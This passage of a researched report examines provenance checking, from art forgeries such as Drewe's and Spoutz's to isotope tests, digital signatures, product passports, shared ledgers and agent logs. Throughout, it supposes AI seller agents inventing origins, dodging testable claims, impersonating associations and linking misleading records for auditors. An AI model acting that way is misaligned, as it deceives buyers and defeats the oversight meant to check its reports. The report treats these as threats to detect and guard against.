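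Forgers have varied widely in how carefully they matched period materials. Han van Meegeren, who forged Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s, mixed his own paints, worked on canvases of the right age and baked the results to crack them, according to Stein. John Myatt, who painted about 200 forgeries from the 1980s on, used emulsion paint and KY jelly. His pictures still sold through Sotheby's and Christie's because his partner had planted false records in respected archives, and buyers trusted those records. Beltracchi claimed that it was easy to paint pictures in which laboratories would find nothing wrong for years. He had a motive to exaggerate his skill, but nothing about the tests contradicts him, since dealers still sell zinc white.

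Passing a test is stronger evidence when the match would be hard to produce by accident or on purpose. Software can count the threads in X-rays of two canvases and show that they came from the same bolt. Researchers did this with eight portraits of children from one Dutch family and found that the painters had cut all eight canvases from a single piece of linen. A forger can buy an old canvas but would struggle to find an offcut from the same piece. The test requires an accepted painting for comparison, and a match doesn't prove who painted the work, because an apprentice in the same workshop could have used the same cloth.

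### Judging a painting from a photograph

Image-based authentication needs only a photograph, whereas the other tests require somebody to handle the object. It is therefore the only method here that could be cheap enough to use on every painting for sale.

The program is a classifier, which sorts images into groups. Sula gives the example of a system that learns from every accepted work by Vincent van Gogh. Developers usually also include images of works by other artists, copies and known forgeries. The program predicts which group each image belongs to, and the training procedure adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test it on images they held back from training. It can then score a disputed painting. In 2019, a system from the Swiss company Art Recognition rated a van Gogh self-portrait 97% likely to be authentic.

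According to Sula, the owner doesn't have to ship a fragile painting, and the software can examine it pixel by pixel and has no stake in the sale, unlike an expert paid by the seller.

A classifier trained on accepted works learns what scholars believed when somebody assembled the training images. Before 2008, specialists regarded *Red Picture with Horses*, Beltracchi's forged Campendonk, as a key work of modernism. A system trained on Campendonk's accepted works at that time would have learned from the forgery too, and might have attributed Beltracchi's other forgeries to Campendonk. Training sets may still have this problem. Beltracchi told Foradini that he had forged around 300 works, that many still hang in museums under other names, and that he owns at least a hundred books that reproduce them.

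A classifier's accuracy rate can also mislead when most of the paintings it judges are misattributed. Stein cites a former director of the Swiss Fine Art Expert Institute, a laboratory in Geneva, who said that 70% to 90% of the works it examined were not by the named artist. The rate may be similar among paintings that owners submit to a classifier, though it isn't the rate for the whole market, presumably because people send laboratories the paintings they already doubt. If 80 out of 100 paintings are misattributed and the classifier judges 90% of both the real and the misattributed ones correctly, it will approve 18 real works and 8 misattributed ones, so an approved painting has only a 69% chance of being real.

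Two systems have produced conflicting results for the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child whose owners hoped it was by Raphael. In January 2023, researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham announced that facial recognition had found a 97% similarity between its Madonna and the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. Bradford called the painting "undoubtedly" a Raphael in its press release. Later that year, Art Recognition's system gave an 85% probability that Raphael had not painted it.

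The two systems measured different things, so their numbers don't necessarily conflict. Facial recognition compares the shapes of faces, which a good copyist would reproduce faithfully, so a high similarity score is almost as consistent with a copy as with an original. Art Recognition's system tried to recognise the way Raphael painted. This is closer to what the owners wanted to know, but it depends more on the choice of training images and the condition of the painting. The owners could not tell from either result which system was wrong, if either was.

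The Bradford group later built a classifier for Raphael's paintings that achieved 98% accuracy in its own trials. Such figures measure how well a program separates works that scholars have already sorted, so they don't predict how it would do against a forger who knows about it. A forger with access to the program could test a photograph of the painting, adjust the painting and try again, as an agent could with software that scans honey descriptions. Art Recognition's terms also forbid clients from naming the software as evidence in court, Sula notes, so a buyer who relied on its score couldn't easily use it to get a refund.

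### From one jar to a marketplace

Chemical tests have an advantage against AI sellers because generating more stories about a jar of honey doesn't change its isotope ratio. To beat the test, a seller has to buy different honey, which takes time and money. As tests spread, an agent might choose suppliers whose honey happens to match the valley's range, but it would still have to find real honey that matches.

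The problem with testing is its cost. Suppose an isotope test costs $300, far more than the premium on one jar. If one test covers 500 jars filled from the same tank, it costs 60 cents per jar.

Testing a single jar only works if the batch is uniform. Suppose a seller adds 50 jars of plain honey to 450 real ones to earn an extra $600. An inspector who tests five jars at random has a 41% chance of picking at least one false jar. A 95% chance requires testing 28 jars, which costs $8,400, and one or two of the real jars will probably fall outside the valley's range by chance. Mixing the 28 samples into one would cut the cost to $300. But if the real jars average 24 and the false ones 30, the mixture would read about 24.6, a difference the seller could attribute to the weather.

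Who chooses the jar matters more than how many jars the laboratory tests. If the seller's agent sends in the sample, it can send honey from the valley and sell something else, and an accurate laboratory report would not describe what customers receive. An inspector can prevent this by buying the honey anonymously, sealing it, and keeping part of it in case the seller disputes the result. The result still applies only to that purchase, not to later deliveries.

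Swaps can also happen after the check. The New York art dealer Ely Sakhai bought genuine Impressionist and modern paintings, had them copied, and sold the copies with the originals' certificates. Later he sold the originals too. The scheme collapsed in 2000, when Christie's and Sotheby's both offered the same Gauguin. The certificates were real and correct, but the experts had examined the originals rather than the copies.

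Even in the art market, where a test costs little compared with the price of the work, sellers and buyers often skip it. The London gallery Dickinson, which had sold the forged Derain to Hilti, told Michalska and colleagues that only chemical analysis would have given a clear answer, but that this "isn't possible for every work". According to Restauro's *Hope in science*, dealers and collectors have relied more on conservators and scientists since the scandal because they learned that they could not trust their eyes. But some people would still rather not know. Beltracchi told Foradini that he and his associates had informed the dealers and auction houses that everything they had sold them was fake and had offered to take the paintings back, but that nobody returned any.

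Laboratory tests can't check some provenance claims. Chemical analysis could show that Campendonk didn't paint *Red Picture with Horses*, but if he had painted it, the analysis could not have shown whether Werner Jägers ever owned it. Ownership usually leaves no trace in paint, wages leave none in cotton, and honey from a family farm can be identical to honey from a large company next door. Buyers pay extra for claims like these, so an agent that learned to avoid testable claims could stop naming the valley the honey comes from and write about the beekeepers instead.

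## Checking documents: lessons from forged art records

Paint doesn't show who has owned a painting, so provenance researchers collect the records left when it changed hands and check whether they agree. These may include dealers' invoices, gallery catalogues and insurers' valuations. John Drewe in London and Eric Spoutz in Michigan each got past these checks for about ten years with forged records.

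### How researchers test a paper trail

Researchers begin with the object. The *Provenance Guide* from the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) recommends examining the front and back of a work for inscriptions, exhibition stickers, collectors' marks and customs stamps. A mark on the back can supply what the museum network CODART calls the "missing link" between two known owners. Researchers then work backwards from the present owner. The Center of the West's *Research Guidelines for Documenting Works of Art* (2013) advise asking each previous owner how they acquired the work. If an owner has died, the researcher interviews people who might know and searches family inventories, letters and account books.

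Provenance research produces a chain of owners, usually with gaps. Suppose a gallery sold a painting to a collector in 1952 and the next record is an auction in 1990. The 38 missing years don't prove anything, because few families keep receipts for that long. But a forger would like such a gap, since a story set inside it contradicts no other record. The researcher therefore looks for a will or an insurance list from those years that mentions the painting.

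Investigators can also look up the names, addresses and dates in each document and test the age of the document itself. A British case shows both checks. In October 2022 Andrew Crowley asked Sotheby's to sell three stone figures, supposedly 3,000 years old and from the Greek islands. He supplied invoices dated 1976 for his grandfather's purchase of the figures from a London dealer. Sotheby's specialists doubted the papers and called the police. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit*, scientists found that the "typewritten" invoices came from a modern printer and that somebody had made the dealer's embossed logo with a pen or an artist's tool. Detectives traced the designer of the typeface, which was not in use until 2001. Pryor (2026), in *Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud*, adds that no John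 Crowley was registered at the address on the invoice in 1976. Crowley pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence in May 2026, more than three and a half years after Sotheby's first had doubts.

A typeface designed after a document's stated date shows that the document was not made on that date, just as a pigment invented after a painting's stated date does for the painting. A typeface or pigment that fits the date does little to prove authenticity.

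The strongest test compares the seller's papers with records that the seller never handled. Journal of Cultural Heritage Crime's *When a Piece of Paper Is Worth Millions* describes a set of supposed Jackson Pollocks from the collection of James Brennerman, a German-born American. A letter from 1972 credited Brennerman with owning 748 of them, equal to two thirds of the works in the standard catalogue of Pollock's art. The papers included decades of correspondence and photographs of a mansion in Chicago, but the photographs turned out to combine a castle in Milan, a Bavarian church and a fountain in Madrid. The letters claimed that Brennerman had paid in cash and moved the pictures in his own trucks. That might explain the lack of sales records, but not why IFAR found no record of such a rich man's life or death in either Germany or the United States.

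Even an authentic document can support a false history. John Re, who sold fake Pollocks and de Koonings on Long Island, held notarized statements from a widow saying that her late husband had bought the works from the artists. A notary confirms who signed a statement, not whether it is true. The widow's family came to suspect that Re had exploited her fragile mental health. IFAR's interviews indicated that her husband had never known Pollock, and Pollock's archives contained no record of the sales.

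### John Drewe and the planted records

In 1986 Drewe answered a classified advertisement in the magazine *Private Eye* from John Myatt, a hard-up art teacher who offered to paint "genuine fakes" for £150. Drewe commissioned pictures in the styles of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson, Graham Sutherland and others. *'The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century'* (Bailey, 1999) reports that detectives believed he made at least £1 million from them. Myatt used household paint, which would have failed a laboratory test, and Houghton (2003) writes in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that the pictures "were not even good forgeries". Drewe made up for their quality by using the Tate's library and archive, which Houghton ran, to give them false provenance.

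Drewe started with single documents. To make a bill of sale, he got an archive to photocopy a page with a dealer's real letterhead. He pasted on new text typed on an old typewriter, sometimes added an image of the archive's stamp, and photocopied the result. The page looked like a copy of an original in a national collection. A buyer could still have exposed the forgery by asking the archive for the original, so Drewe later planted forged originals in archives.

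Drewe gave the Tate £20,000 towards cataloguing its archive. *Exploitation of the Tate Archives* (Bailey, 1998) quotes a letter from the Tate saying it was "bowled over" by his generosity. As a registered reader, he had access to the records of the Hanover Gallery, a London dealer, and he slipped a photograph of a fake Giacometti into an album of works the Hanover had handled in the 1950s. Houghton could not explain how anyone did this in a room with at most five readers and a member of staff sitting a few feet away. But archive staff watch for people removing papers, not adding them as Drewe did.

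John Drewe removed real exhibition catalogues from the National Art Library at London's Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) and left forged ones in their place. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) describes how he rusted the staples and stained the pages to make them look old. The museum's entry for one of the forgeries, *Forged exhibition catalogue produced by John Drewe*, shows how closely he followed the original. The real exhibition, of works "by members of the entertainment world", opened on 15 April. Drewe changed this to works "with contributions from" such people, which allowed it to include a Giacometti, and moved the opening to 14 April.

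Drewe also tricked an order of Catholic priests into supplying papers for several of the Sutherlands. An American, Armand Bartos, paid $175,000 for a Giacometti nude that appeared in one of the forged catalogues. *The Modernist fakes mountain* (The Art Newspaper, 1999) reports that Drewe then steered the owner to Art Research Associates, a firm he had invented, which authenticated the picture for a fee.

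The check that careful buyers trust most failed, because anyone who looked up the Giacometti in the library would have found it there. Expert opinion also failed, partly because it depended on the same papers. One Nicholson specialist doubted a picture but decided he must be mistaken after he saw the documents.

The checks that worked used sources that Drewe had not reached. One may have worked early, when Drewe offered the Tate a painting by Roger Bissière. A curator testified that the gallery declined it because the artist's family in Paris raised doubts about it. Houghton remembers that the quality was too poor to interest the Tate and that nobody suspected a forgery. If the curator was right, the Tate had a warning about Drewe before it took £20,000 from him.

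Later, dealers asked the Tate's archivist, Jennifer Booth, to confirm that their photocopies matched originals in the archive. She couldn't find the originals. At first she thought they had most likely been misfiled or stolen, but she gradually came to suspect that they had never existed. Nobody acted on her reports, because nothing yet tied the forged papers to Drewe. In 1995 the Giacometti Association objected to Bartos's picture, and Sotheby's withdrew it shortly before its catalogue went to press. The National Art Library provided solid evidence of the tampering, because it had a second copy of one of the catalogues Drewe had replaced. The real catalogue listed one Giacometti and had no pictures, while the forged one listed three and illustrated one of them.

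By then the fraud had run for about nine years. In February 1999 a court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison and Myatt to one. Myatt had painted more than 200 pictures for Drewe, of which only about 70 have been recovered.

### Eric Spoutz and the details that did not fit

Spoutz owned a legitimate gallery and sold fakes on the side, with forged receipts, bills of sale and letters attributed to dead lawyers. He typed the documents on old paper with a vintage typewriter and mentioned real people who had worked at real galleries. The fakes were purported minor works by major artists such as Willem de Kooning and Joan Mitchell. An FBI agent quoted in Antiques and the Arts Weekly's *FBI Warns Of Dealer Who Forges Papers To Sell Fake Art* explained that if a forger copies a known picture, a buyer can find the real one.

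Public exposure did not stop Spoutz from selling forgeries. When somebody openly accused him in 2005, he responded by selling under aliases such as "Robert Chad Smith", according to *Michigan Art Dealer Arrested And Charged With Fraud* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. His buyers' own checks also failed, although his provenance papers were full of mistakes. Some of the addresses did not exist, and others were in the middle of a road junction. One letter, dated four years before the United States introduced ZIP codes, had a ZIP code in its letterhead. Many of the sales had supposedly taken place before Spoutz was born.

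A buyer with a map could have found the bad addresses in minutes. The typewriter evidence was harder to spot because it required comparing papers from several sales, which the FBI had. A letter supposedly from a business in the 1950s had the same type as one from a firm in another state three decades later. In a private university's collection, investigators also found the real letter that Spoutz had used as the model for a forgery.

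The agent quoted above worked on the case for more than three years after inheriting it from a colleague. Spoutz kept selling for a year after the FBI first approached him, according to a prosecutor cited in CBS News' *Michigan Art Dealer Gets Over 3 Years In Prison For Fraud*. In February 2017 a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Michigan Art Dealer Sentenced To More Than 3 Years In Prison* reports that he took in at least $1.45 million over a decade. The FBI recovered about 40 fakes and thought hundreds more might be in circulation.

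An AI agent could easily avoid most of his mistakes by looking up every address, checking when ZIP codes began and giving each invented firm its own style. Drewe's scheme would be harder to automate, because somebody had to go to a reading room and slip a photograph into an album.

### Invoices and certificates written by AI

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that people were using chatbots to forge invoices, provenance papers and certificates of authenticity for art. Fakti's summary of the story, *Fraudsters are using AI to generate art authenticity documents* (2025), quotes Filippo Guerini-Maraldi, head of fine art at the insurance broker Howden, who had seen many fake documents in his career and thought AI made them look more realistic. Forgers used to steal or copy an institution's forms. In ArtDependence's summary, *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025), Harry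 Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns says AI has made forgery easier and faster, since forgers no longer have to invent a professor themselves.

The story's main example was an insurance claim for a collection of decorative paintings. The claimant sent dozens of certificates, which seemed convincing until the loss adjuster noticed that the description field was identical on every one. ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation* also attributes the discovery to the claimant's oversight, whereas Wilkins, in *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*, credits clues in the files' metadata. If the identical descriptions exposed the forgery, the case is less reassuring than it sounds. Repeating text is the same kind of mistake as Spoutz's use of a single typewriter, and a forger can avoid it by asking a chatbot for a different description for each certificate.

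Some owners unknowingly passed on false papers after they asked a chatbot to trace a work's history and it gave them references to records that didn't exist. An owner who gets a precise shelf mark has little reason to suspect it. The problem extends well beyond art. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large archive, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents, and that they always give an answer, even when the sources don't contain one. "Always" is now too strong, since at least one recent model has declined to recommend a company it could not verify.

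Invented references also use up the time of the people who could expose them. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. A librarian there said it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist, and that the library would probably have to limit how long it spends on verification. Booth faced the same difficulty at the Tate with a handful of photocopies. If sellers' agents produced 10,000 false references and an archivist spent 20 minutes searching for each, the searches would take more than 3,300 hours.

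It is hard to say how common AI-made paperwork has become. The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026) reports that the British insurer detected more than £230 million in bogus claims in 2025, some with AI-made accident scenes and documents. The legal publisher i-law cites 444,000 reports to Britain's national fraud database that year, up 6%. Both totals include fraud of every kind, so neither shows how much AI contributed, and both leave out forgeries that nobody noticed. Forgers can also still succeed without AI, as Crowley did when he got as far as Sotheby's with invoices made on an ordinary printer.

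### Does it matter whether a machine wrote it?

Grace Best-Devereux, a claims adjuster at Sedgwick, looks for signs of AI in a digital document's metadata, such as the file's creation date and the program used to make it. Metadata can expose a forgery, for example when a valuation dated 2009 is in a file that an image generator created last week. But a forger can print the page and scan it, which creates a new file with new metadata. A recent file date isn't suspicious in itself, because honest owners also scan their old papers. Neither Fakti nor Wilkins reports how often such checks succeed. Best-Devereux told the *Financial Times* that she may soon be unable to spot suspicious documents by looking for text that seems wrong.

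Detection software has a similar weakness because its developers measure its error rate on specific models and types of text, and a forger can switch to a newer model.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would help little with new documents, because it would show whether AI wrote the papers, not where the goods came from. Suppose a marketplace receives papers for 1,000 goods, and 20 sets are false. Forgers used AI to write 18 of those. But 60% of the honest sellers also used AI, perhaps because their English is poor or they dislike writing letters, which adds 588 true sets. The detector would flag 606 sets, and only 3% of them would be false, barely more than the 2% among all the papers.

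For a supposedly old document, however, such as a letter dated 1976, proof of AI authorship would be as decisive as Crowley's typeface, because chatbots could not write letters then. But a detector that makes mistakes would still raise many false alarms if forgeries were rare. A flag would therefore justify a closer look at a letter, but not an accusation.

Pictures of documents have the same problem and show less of the evidence. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that banks, employers and insurers now routinely accept photographs of cheques, receipts and damage, and that models such as Google's Gemini 3 can generate photorealistic images of them. A photograph of Crowley's invoice would have hidden the pen-work in the logo. Houghton thought that most of Drewe's scheme would have been impossible without the photocopier,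 and that buyers who accept photocopies as proof arguably deserve to be fooled. A buyer of an expensive painting can insist on handling the original papers, but a supplier's invoice for a jar of honey may only ever have existed as a PDF.

### Sources a forger cannot write to

A document can fit an outside source, as when a letter names a dealer who really did trade at the address given in 1959. The source can also confirm the sale itself, as when the dealer's own ledger has an entry for the painting. A forger can make a document fit just by reading the source, but has to alter the source to get a false confirmation.

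AI weakens the first type of check much more than the second. An agent can read directories, old maps and the history of typefaces faster than any human forger, and its inventions will fit better as more of these sources go online. But generating more invoices doesn't add an entry to someone else's ledger. The exception is a source that the forger can read but doesn't know about, such as the library's second catalogue, which Drewe could have matched if he had known it was there.

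The web is a poor substitute for an archive because anyone can add to it. ArtsWave's *Artificial Authenticity* describes people using AI to generate gallery websites with invented exhibition histories and to plant online coverage that makes an artist seem established. Drewe also planted false records, but he used a donation to gain access to an archive and rusty staples to make his documents look old.

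Suppose a seller's agent sends a marketplace five papers for a batch of Alder Valley honey.

| Paper | Outside source to check | Could the agent have written to that source? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice from a beekeeper | The beekeeper's own sales records | Not if the beekeeper is real and honest |
| Letter from the beekeepers' association | The association's files and its list of members' hives | No |
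| Laboratory report | The laboratory's copy | No, though the seller may have picked the sample |
| Photograph of the hives | A visit to the site | No, but a visit costs far more than an email |
| Article about the family on a food website | The website's publisher | Yes, if the agent set up the website |

The marketplace should look up the association's email address itself. If it uses the one on the letter, the seller's agent may answer, just as Drewe's invented firm answered for the Giacometti. The marketplace should also ask how much honey the beekeeper sold, because an agent could buy 100 real jars and use the real invoice as proof for 500.

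Sellers must not be able to alter the records used to check their claims. Drewe gained access to archives by making donations. Houghton concluded that libraries must treat donors like any other reader, but admitted that this can be awkward. A beekeepers' association sponsored by a honey shop would face the same awkwardness. Keeping dated copies in several places is an easier protection, since a forger would have to find and alter all of them.

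Insisting on confirmation is unfair to some honest sellers. A seller's grandfather may have paid cash for a painting and thrown away the receipt, and a beekeeper with twelve hives may belong to no association. Their papers look just like those of Brennerman, whose letters contained an excuse for every missing record. A buyer can refuse to pay for the history without calling the seller a liar, for example by offering $8 for the honey instead of $20.

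## Signed records, product passports and agent logs

A beekeepers' association that gets thousands of emails asking whether it really wrote a letter could sign its letters digitally. Anyone could then confirm where a letter came from in a fraction of a second, without contacting the association. A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that its contents are true.

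### How a digital signature works

The signing software first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash.

The signer keeps a private key secret and has a public key that anyone can look up. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, a reader's software hashes the file again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the new hash.

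RSA, one of the oldest methods, can be worked by hand with tiny numbers. Suppose the association's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the hash of its letter is 5. To sign the letter, the association raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The reader raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the same as the hash. If somebody has altered the letter so that its hash is 8, the calculation still gives 5, so the check fails. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.

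The reader also needs to know whose key it is. Usually a company checks the signer's identity and then issues a certificate linking the key to a name. A trusted time stamp shows that the signature existed by a certain date.

Suppose the honey shop's agent fills 500 jars with an imported blend on 1 March, writes "Batch 114: honey from Alder Valley" and signs the record with the shop's key. An inspector who checks the signature in December will find it valid. If a clerk corrected the record to "imported blend", the check would fail because the text would no longer match what the agent signed.

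The signature makes it hard for the shop to deny the claim later. It also stops the agent from impersonating the association, however well it imitates the notepaper. But the agent could invent an association, give it a website and a key, and sign as many letters as it liked, so the inspector still has to find out which key belongs to the real beekeepers.

### Content credentials for pictures and documents

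The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signing the history of images, videos and documents. A camera or editing program that supports the standard lists statements about a file, such as its creation time and whether AI made it. The device or program adds a hash of the content, signs the list, and usually stores the result, called a Content Credential, inside the file. Programs that edit the file later can add signed lists of their changes.

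A valid credential shows that the information is intact and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA states that a credential doesn't show whether the information is true. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity.

Using the C2PA standard is voluntary, and anyone can strip a credential from a file. If the creator added an invisible watermark, it can lead back to a copy of the credential stored online. A missing credential therefore proves little, and C2PA itself answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without one.

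Trusted devices can also sign things they shouldn't. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer discovered that its multiple-exposure function could put a valid credential on a picture the camera had not taken.

A signed photograph of beehives is better evidence than an unsigned one, since a forger can't get a trusted camera's signature just by typing a prompt. But nothing in the photograph connects the hives to the jar. The standard also lets industries add their own statements, including supply-chain information, so an agent could put "Alder Valley" in a credential and it would pass the signature check.

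### The EU's product passports

The European Union is introducing digital product passports, which are sets of data about physical goods that people open by scanning a code on the product, its packaging or its papers. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1781* (2024) sets the framework and leaves the details for each type of product to later rules. It excludes food, so honey won't get a passport under this law.

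| Goods | Date |
|---|---|
| Batteries for electric vehicles, e-bikes and e-scooters, and industrial batteries over 2 kWh | Passport mandatory from 18 February 2027 |
| Iron and steel | Rules planned for 2026 |
| Textiles, tyres and aluminium | Rules planned for 2027 |
| Furniture | Rules planned for 2028 |
| Mattresses, computers and phones | Rules planned for 2029 |
| Toys | New safety law applies from August 2030 |

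The planned dates are when the European Commission aims to adopt rules, which normally can't apply until at least 18 months later. The Commission's *Digital Product Passport* (2026), an FAQ, adds that a product on the list won't necessarily need a passport.

The data will also vary by product, and may include materials, durability and repair instructions. For batteries, *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026) counts 71 data points in the Commission's guidance, only some of which are mandatory at the start. *How automakers should be preparing for the EU battery passport deadline* (Lead the Charge, 2026) describes the battery passport as a QR code linked to data on the battery's origins and production methods.

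The company that puts a product on the market keeps the passport, or pays a provider to do so, and stores a back-up copy with an independent provider. It also registers the product's identifier in a central registry, which opened on 20 July 2026, according to the EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026). The company must prove its identity electronically before registering, and again at least every three years. It can then download a sealed proof of registration with its name, the time, and a hash of that version of the passport. If the company later changes the passport, the hash will no longer match.

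All this makes it hard to register goods anonymously or change a passport unnoticed, but it does much less to stop a verified company from entering false data. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026), the registry's software checks that the required data are present and in the right format, that the passport covers the right unit (a model, a batch or a single item) and, where relevant, that the customs code is in the permitted range and the link to the back-up works. National market surveillance authorities, which inspect goods on sale, are responsible for checking whether the data are correct. No general rule requires an independent certifier to check the entries, though rules for particular products may.

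Customs computers will compare each import's registration number with the registry once the Commission connects the two, which it has until 2030 to do. That check will catch unregistered goods but not registered goods with a false origin.

Nobody yet knows how often passport entries will be wrong, because no passport is mandatory until February. Companies have also had little time to prepare. CDX's *EU Digital Product Passport* (2026), a vendor's news page, reports that six technical standards came into force in July while those on security and authentication were still drafts. Abrosimov (2026) writes in *Snart må industrien vise frem et eget pass*, a Norwegian opinion piece, that the last standards arrived on 16 September. Its headline warns that very few companies are ready.

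### Shared ledgers

Several companies keep copies of a shared ledger, a list of records in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If a packer changes "imported blend" to "Alder Valley" in an old entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next, and the other companies' copies still show the original. A ledger provides from the start the kind of second copy that exposed one of John Drewe's forged catalogues. Blockchains are the best-known type of shared ledger, and C2PA says some of its members already use them to store credentials, although its standard doesn't require them.

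Ledgers can also catch a shop that buys enough valley honey for 100 jars and uses the invoice to sell 500 jars under that name. If the beekeeper enters the sale and the shop has to enter every jar it fills, the ledger will show 34 kg coming in and 170 kg going out. A program can do this subtraction for every shop in the country at almost no cost.

In a trial with IBM, Walmart used a ledger to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm in 2.2 seconds, compared with nearly seven days using its usual methods. That speed is very useful when food is making people ill, but the trial did not measure how many of the records were true.

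TradeLens, a ledger for shipping documents that IBM built with the shipping company Maersk, closed in early 2023. The companies said the platform was viable but that they hadn't achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed. A ledger for honey would have the same problem. If the beekeeper never joins, the shop's agent enters both sides of the sale, so the recorded quantities always balance.

### Tying the record to the jar

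A passport or ledger entry also needs a binding, which ties the record to one physical object. Without a binding, a seller can use a true record to sell a different object.

The weakest binding is a printed code shared by many goods. *Ecommerce Europe urges flexible product passport rules for apparel brands* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the online retailers' association wants "flexible granularity" for clothing. Passports for whole models would save shops work, but if every shirt of one model has the same code, a counterfeiter can print it on any number of shirts, and every scan will open the real passport.

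Giving each jar its own code helps if someone collects the scans. Suppose 5% of buyers scan their jars. A relabeller who prints one real code on 200 jars will produce about ten scans of the same code from different places, which looks suspicious. A more careful relabeller copies 200 different codes from 200 real jars. An agent could collect these codes from photographs that customers post online. A duplicate then appears only when the buyers of both the real jar and its copy scan them, which happens for one pair in 400. The chance of any duplicate among the 200 pairs is about 39%, and a duplicate doesn't show which jar is the copy.

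Engraved numbers are harder to remove than stickers but not much harder to copy. Gem laboratories engrave a report number on the edge of a diamond, and they have found lab-grown diamonds engraved with the report numbers of natural ones. A buyer who looks up the number finds a real report on a different diamond. A careful cheat uses a stone of nearly the same weight and cut as the one in the report.

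Some chips are easier to copy than others. A cheap one transmits the same number to every reader, so a forger can record it and write it to a blank chip. A better one contains a private key. The reader sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the reader checks the signature with the public key. Recording old signatures doesn't help, because the next reader will send a different number. The forger's easiest option is then to reuse a real chip, by peeling it off an empty jar or refilling the jar. A chip that breaks when somebody opens the lid makes refilling harder.

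Some objects need no tag because their surface is already unique. A camera photographs the fibres in a sheet of paper or the fine cracks in a painting, which nobody can easily reproduce, and software stores a description of the pattern to compare with later photographs. If experts had recorded the surfaces of the paintings that Ely Sakhai bought, his copies would have failed the comparison despite their real certificates. But cleaning and damage change a surface, so the software must allow for some difference, and a looser match lets more copies through. The method is nearly useless for honey, because a camera can record patterns in the glass and the label but not in the honey itself, which is what the relabeller swaps.

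Bindings also fail when people take goods apart or mix them. REBELION, a battery research project, points out in *The EU Battery Passport stops at the pack* (2026) that the passport belongs to the whole battery pack, so information is lost when a recycler splits the pack into modules and cells. A honey packer may pour barrels from six beekeepers into one tank, after which the barrel tags no longer show which honey came from whom.

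### Who writes the first record

Even a perfect binding would only tie the jar of honey to whatever somebody first wrote about it. Every later check of a hash, seal or ledger compares the record with that first entry, not with the hives.

The first entry is therefore the easiest place to lie. Under the EU's rules, the company selling the product usually writes it, because the manufacturer or importer creates the passport and is legally responsible for its accuracy. In a shop like Andon Market, the agent would probably write it. The agent would already have permission to write to the record, so it could add a false entry without having to break in, as a human forger had to do to plant a false record in an archive.

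Automatic format checks could even encourage fabrication. Suppose a honey passport had a compulsory field for the valley of origin, but the supplier's invoice gave no origin. The software would reject the entry if an honest agent left the field blank, but accept it if an agent invented a valley. A form should at least accept "unknown" as an answer.

The first entry would be better coming from someone who saw the honey leave the hives. A beekeeper could sign each barrel's weight and date before selling it, and the shop's agent could then cite the record but not write it. The beekeeper also profits from the valley's name and may top up a barrel with something cheaper. But a false entry would then require two parties, at least one of whom would need to have physical barrels.

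### The agent's own log

An AI seller works through software that can store, in order, every email it opens, every search it runs and every draft it writes. Human forgers rarely leave this kind of evidence. Drewe, for example, kept no minute-by-minute account of which letterheads he had copied.

A marketplace could build on this by requiring a source for each claim. The system would save incoming invoices and emails before the agent read them, with a hash and a time stamp. When the agent wrote a listing, it would have to link each factual claim to one of the saved records. A program would reject claims with no link, and an auditor would open a sample of the rest. For one jar, the result might look like this:

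| Claim in the listing | Record the agent linked | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "340 g" | Supplier's invoice | "Honey, 340 g" | Supported |
| "Packed in March" | Bottling plant's bill | A date of 9 March | Supported |
| "From Alder Valley" | Supplier's email | "Various countries" | Contradicted |
| "Gathered by the Moreno family" | The agent's own notes | An earlier draft of the listing | No outside source |

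A program can reject the claim about the Moreno family because the agent wrote the record it linked. A person or another model has to read the email to check the claim about the valley.

The auditor also needs a list of everything the agent opened, not just the records it chose to link. Otherwise the agent could link an old email that mentions Alder Valley and leave out the invoice that contradicts it. The full list also helps assign blame. If the agent opened an invoice for imported honey two minutes before it wrote "Alder Valley", it had seen evidence against that origin. If it never found any origin, it made one up to fill the gap. The log would also show whether the owner had ordered the label, as long as the owner typed the order.

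Andon Labs already makes this comparison when it separates lies from memory errors in its vending-machine simulations. But it runs the whole simulation and has no reason to hide the records.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe in *LEDGER* a tool that runs alongside an agent and links its final claims to the files, commands and checks behind them. They tried it on two sessions with a coding agent. In one, the agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. The trace showed that the first tests covered only the function's main behaviour, and that the agent later noticed a problem with missing data, fixed it and tested the fix separately. A reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

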